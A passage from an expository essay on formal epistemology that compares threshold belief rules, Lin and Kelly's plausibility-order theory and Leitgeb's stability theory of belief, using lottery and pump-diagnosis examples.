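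Setting different thresholds for different claims can prevent this, but then someone may not believe a claim even though they would come to believe it whichever way a further question was answered. Suppose that exactly one of three tickets will win, and their probabilities of winning are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone believes that a ticket will win if the probability of that is at least 0.75, and that it will lose if the probability of that is at least 0.85. Ticket 2 has a 0.8 chance of losing, so they don't yet believe that it will lose. If they learn that ticket 3 has lost, ticket 1's probability of winning rises to 0.78, so they will believe that ticket 1 will win and hence that ticket 2 will lose. If they learn that ticket 3 has won, they will also believe that ticket 2 has lost, because only one ticket can win.

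With three or more tickets, no set of thresholds below 1 avoids both problems. Lin and Kelly trace the difficulty to a mismatch between two ways of learning. A person can form beliefs from their probabilities and then revise the beliefs when evidence arrives. Or they can update the probabilities first and form beliefs from the result. Lin and Kelly's test is that both should lead to the same beliefs. If p is the original set of probabilities and E is the evidence, then

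beliefs(p), revised by E = beliefs(p updated on E)

A person whose beliefs pass this test could "kick away the underlying probabilities" and still believe what a full Bayesian would.

### A theorem about adding new information

The obvious way to revise a belief is to add the new information to it, as long as the two are consistent. Someone who believes that the fault is in the seal or the bearing, and then learns that the seal is sound, would conclude that it is in the bearing. This rule is part of the best-known theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985.

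Lin and Kelly proved that when a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible way of forming beliefs both passes their test and always revises by adding. By "sensible" they mean that

- each answer is believed for some range of probabilities
- for some other range, the person believes only that the truth is one of several answers
- the beliefs are never contradictory
- a person who believes an answer keeps believing it as their probabilities move in a straight line towards certainty in that answer.

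Adding new information to an outright belief can go wrong. Suppose you know that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot has shown you some car keys, so your probabilities are 0.5 for Nogot, 0.27 for Havit and 0.23 for neither. You might reasonably believe that one of them owns a Ford. Then you learn that Nogot was pretending to own one. If you add this to your belief, you will conclude that Havit owns a Ford. But Nogot's keys were the main reason for your belief, and the updated probabilities are 0.54 for Havit and 0.46 for neither.

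Always believing the most probable answer avoids the conflict, but only by violating the second condition, because it selects a single answer whenever there is no tie. If the person remembers how all the answers rank, this method passes Lin and Kelly's test. When evidence rules out the top answer, the person believes the next one.

### Keeping an order instead of a winner

In Lin and Kelly's solution, one answer counts as more plausible than another only if it is more than t times as probable, for some fixed t above 1. The person believes that the truth is among the answers that no other answer beats in this way. When evidence rules out some answers, the person applies the same plausibility order to the rest. Isaac Levi had already described this way of forming beliefs, and the method of revising them comes from Yoav Shoham.

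In the lottery, if t is 1.5, the person believes that ticket 1 will win, because it is twice as probable as either of the others. Withdrawing ticket 3 doesn't change the odds between tickets 1 and 2, so the person still believes this. If t is 2 or more, the person doesn't believe it before or after the withdrawal.

For the first pump, with probabilities of 0.5 for the seal, 0.3 for the bearing and 0.2 for the valve, let t be 2. The seal is 2.5 times as probable as the valve, but the other two pairs are too close to separate. The technician therefore believes that the fault is in the seal or the bearing, and stores the order "seal above valve". What happens next depends on the inspection:

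- If the bearing turns out to be sound, the seal and the valve remain. The seal is above the valve, so the technician believes "seal".
- If the seal turns out to be sound, the bearing and the valve remain. Neither is above the other, so the technician believes "bearing or valve".

Updating the full posterior gives the same beliefs. In the first case, the probabilities are 0.71 for the seal and 0.29 for the valve, and in the second they are 0.6 for the bearing and 0.4 for the valve.

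The method works because ruling out some answers never changes the odds between the others, and the stored order depends only on those odds. It requires much less than the full posterior, since three answers have only 19 possible orders. But the order must include the answers that the technician doesn't currently believe, or the technician would have nothing to fall back on when an inspection cleared the seal and the bearing.

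### Beliefs that stay probable

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps the AGM rule for adding new information but restricts what people should believe beforehand. A person's strongest belief must stay probable, say above 1/2, after they learn anything compatible with it. Their other beliefs are the ones that follow from it.

With a finite list of possibilities, there is a quick way to check this. The most damaging evidence would leave only the least probable possibility covered by the belief, together with everything the belief excludes. The belief is therefore stable if

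smallest probability inside > total probability outside

In the tennis example, "New York or Boston" is stable, because 0.48 is more than 0.04. For the first pump, "seal" isn't stable, because 0.5 is not more than 0.3 + 0.2. "Seal or bearing" is stable, because 0.3 is more than 0.2.

The lottery paradox doesn't arise under this theory. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, each ticket has a 0.01 probability of winning, so a belief that rules out any ticket excludes at least as much probability as any single possibility it allows. The person can therefore believe only that some ticket will win. The theory also preserves a version of the threshold rule. For the first pump, the technician believes exactly the claims with a probability of at least 0.8. But that threshold depends on the pump's probabilities, and another pump would have a different one.

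Because Leitgeb's theory revises beliefs by adding, Lin and Kelly's theorem implies that it must fail their test in some cases. The lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is one of them. At first no ticket can be excluded, since 1/2 is not more than 1/4 + 1/4, and 1/4 is not more than 1/4. When the organisers withdraw ticket 3, a person who revises by adding believes only that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. But the updated probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which make "ticket 1 will win" stable, so someone who updated the probabilities first could believe that ticket 1 will win.

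This failure is fairly mild. As Lin and Kelly note, Leitgeb showed that rules of this kind can pass half of the test, in that beliefs formed from the updated probabilities imply all the revised beliefs. Someone who discarded the probabilities may then miss a conclusion but won't reach one that the probabilities don't support.

The two theories lead to different beliefs when an inspection rules out the seal in the first pump. On Leitgeb's theory, the technician combines this with "seal or bearing" and believes "bearing", a definite answer with a probability of 0.6. On Lin and Kelly's, with t at 2, the technician believes "bearing or valve", which is certainly right but less useful.

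Staffel has a different objection to Leitgeb. He agrees that beliefs simplify reasoning, but he also gives them ideal rules that he admits people can't fully obey. Staffel objects that beliefs no longer save effort if their rules are too hard to follow. She adds that neither Leitgeb's theory nor Lin and Kelly's covers reasoning that mixes beliefs with credences, as the tennis example does.

### How the list of possibilities affects beliefs

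Suppose the pump has a front and a rear bearing, and the technician now lists them separately, with a probability of 0.15 each. On Leitgeb's theory, "seal or bearing" is no longer stable, because its least probable part now has a probability of 0.15, less than the valve's 0.2. The technician has to give up the belief without having learned anything new.

On Lin and Kelly's theory, the finer list makes the technician bolder instead of more cautious. The seal, at 0.5, is now more than twice as probable as each of the other entries, so the technician believes "seal". Lin and Kelly say that beliefs are always relative to a question, and Leitgeb accepts as a drawback of his theory that beliefs depend strongly on how a person divides up the possibilities. A full posterior doesn't have this problem, because the probability of a bearing fault is 0.3 on either list.

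Both theories also deal with evidence that rules out some of the listed possibilities, but most evidence only makes some of them more or less probable. Suppose a sound from the first pump is ten times as probable with a stuck valve as with either other fault. The sound is compatible with "seal or bearing", but it lowers the probability of that belief from 0.8 to 0.29. The technician can't detect this drop from the stored belief, or from the order "seal above valve", because neither includes how much more probable the seal was.

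A longer list can solve this problem in principle. Each entry would pair a fault with a possible reading, such as the vibration recording that an engineer later found.

| | With such a recording | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bearing | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Valve | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Finding the recording now rules out the right-hand column. With t at 2, the stored order on the left ranks the seal and the bearing equally, above the valve, so the technician believes "seal or bearing", which the full posterior also supports. But somebody has to think of the recording in advance. With ten possible yes-or-no readings, the list would have 3,072 entries.

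Even a belief that passes these tests may not be enough to choose a repair. Under both theories, one should believe "seal" for the second pump, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and also for a pump with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Lin and Kelly's order is also the same for both pumps. With the repair costs given earlier, replacing the seal is the best choice for the second pump, but for the other pump it has an expected cost of $2,700, against $2,000 for replacing the bearing.

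A mechanic who notices how serious a mistake would be could set the belief aside and go back to the probabilities, as Staffel thinks people do. Even someone who never stored the probabilities may be able to do this. Jonathan Weisberg suggests that people work out their confidence when they recall something, partly from how easily it comes to mind and how much related information comes with it. A mechanic who remembers the first pump's pressure log could do the same, but someone who reads only "seal" in the maintenance log has nothing to work it out from.
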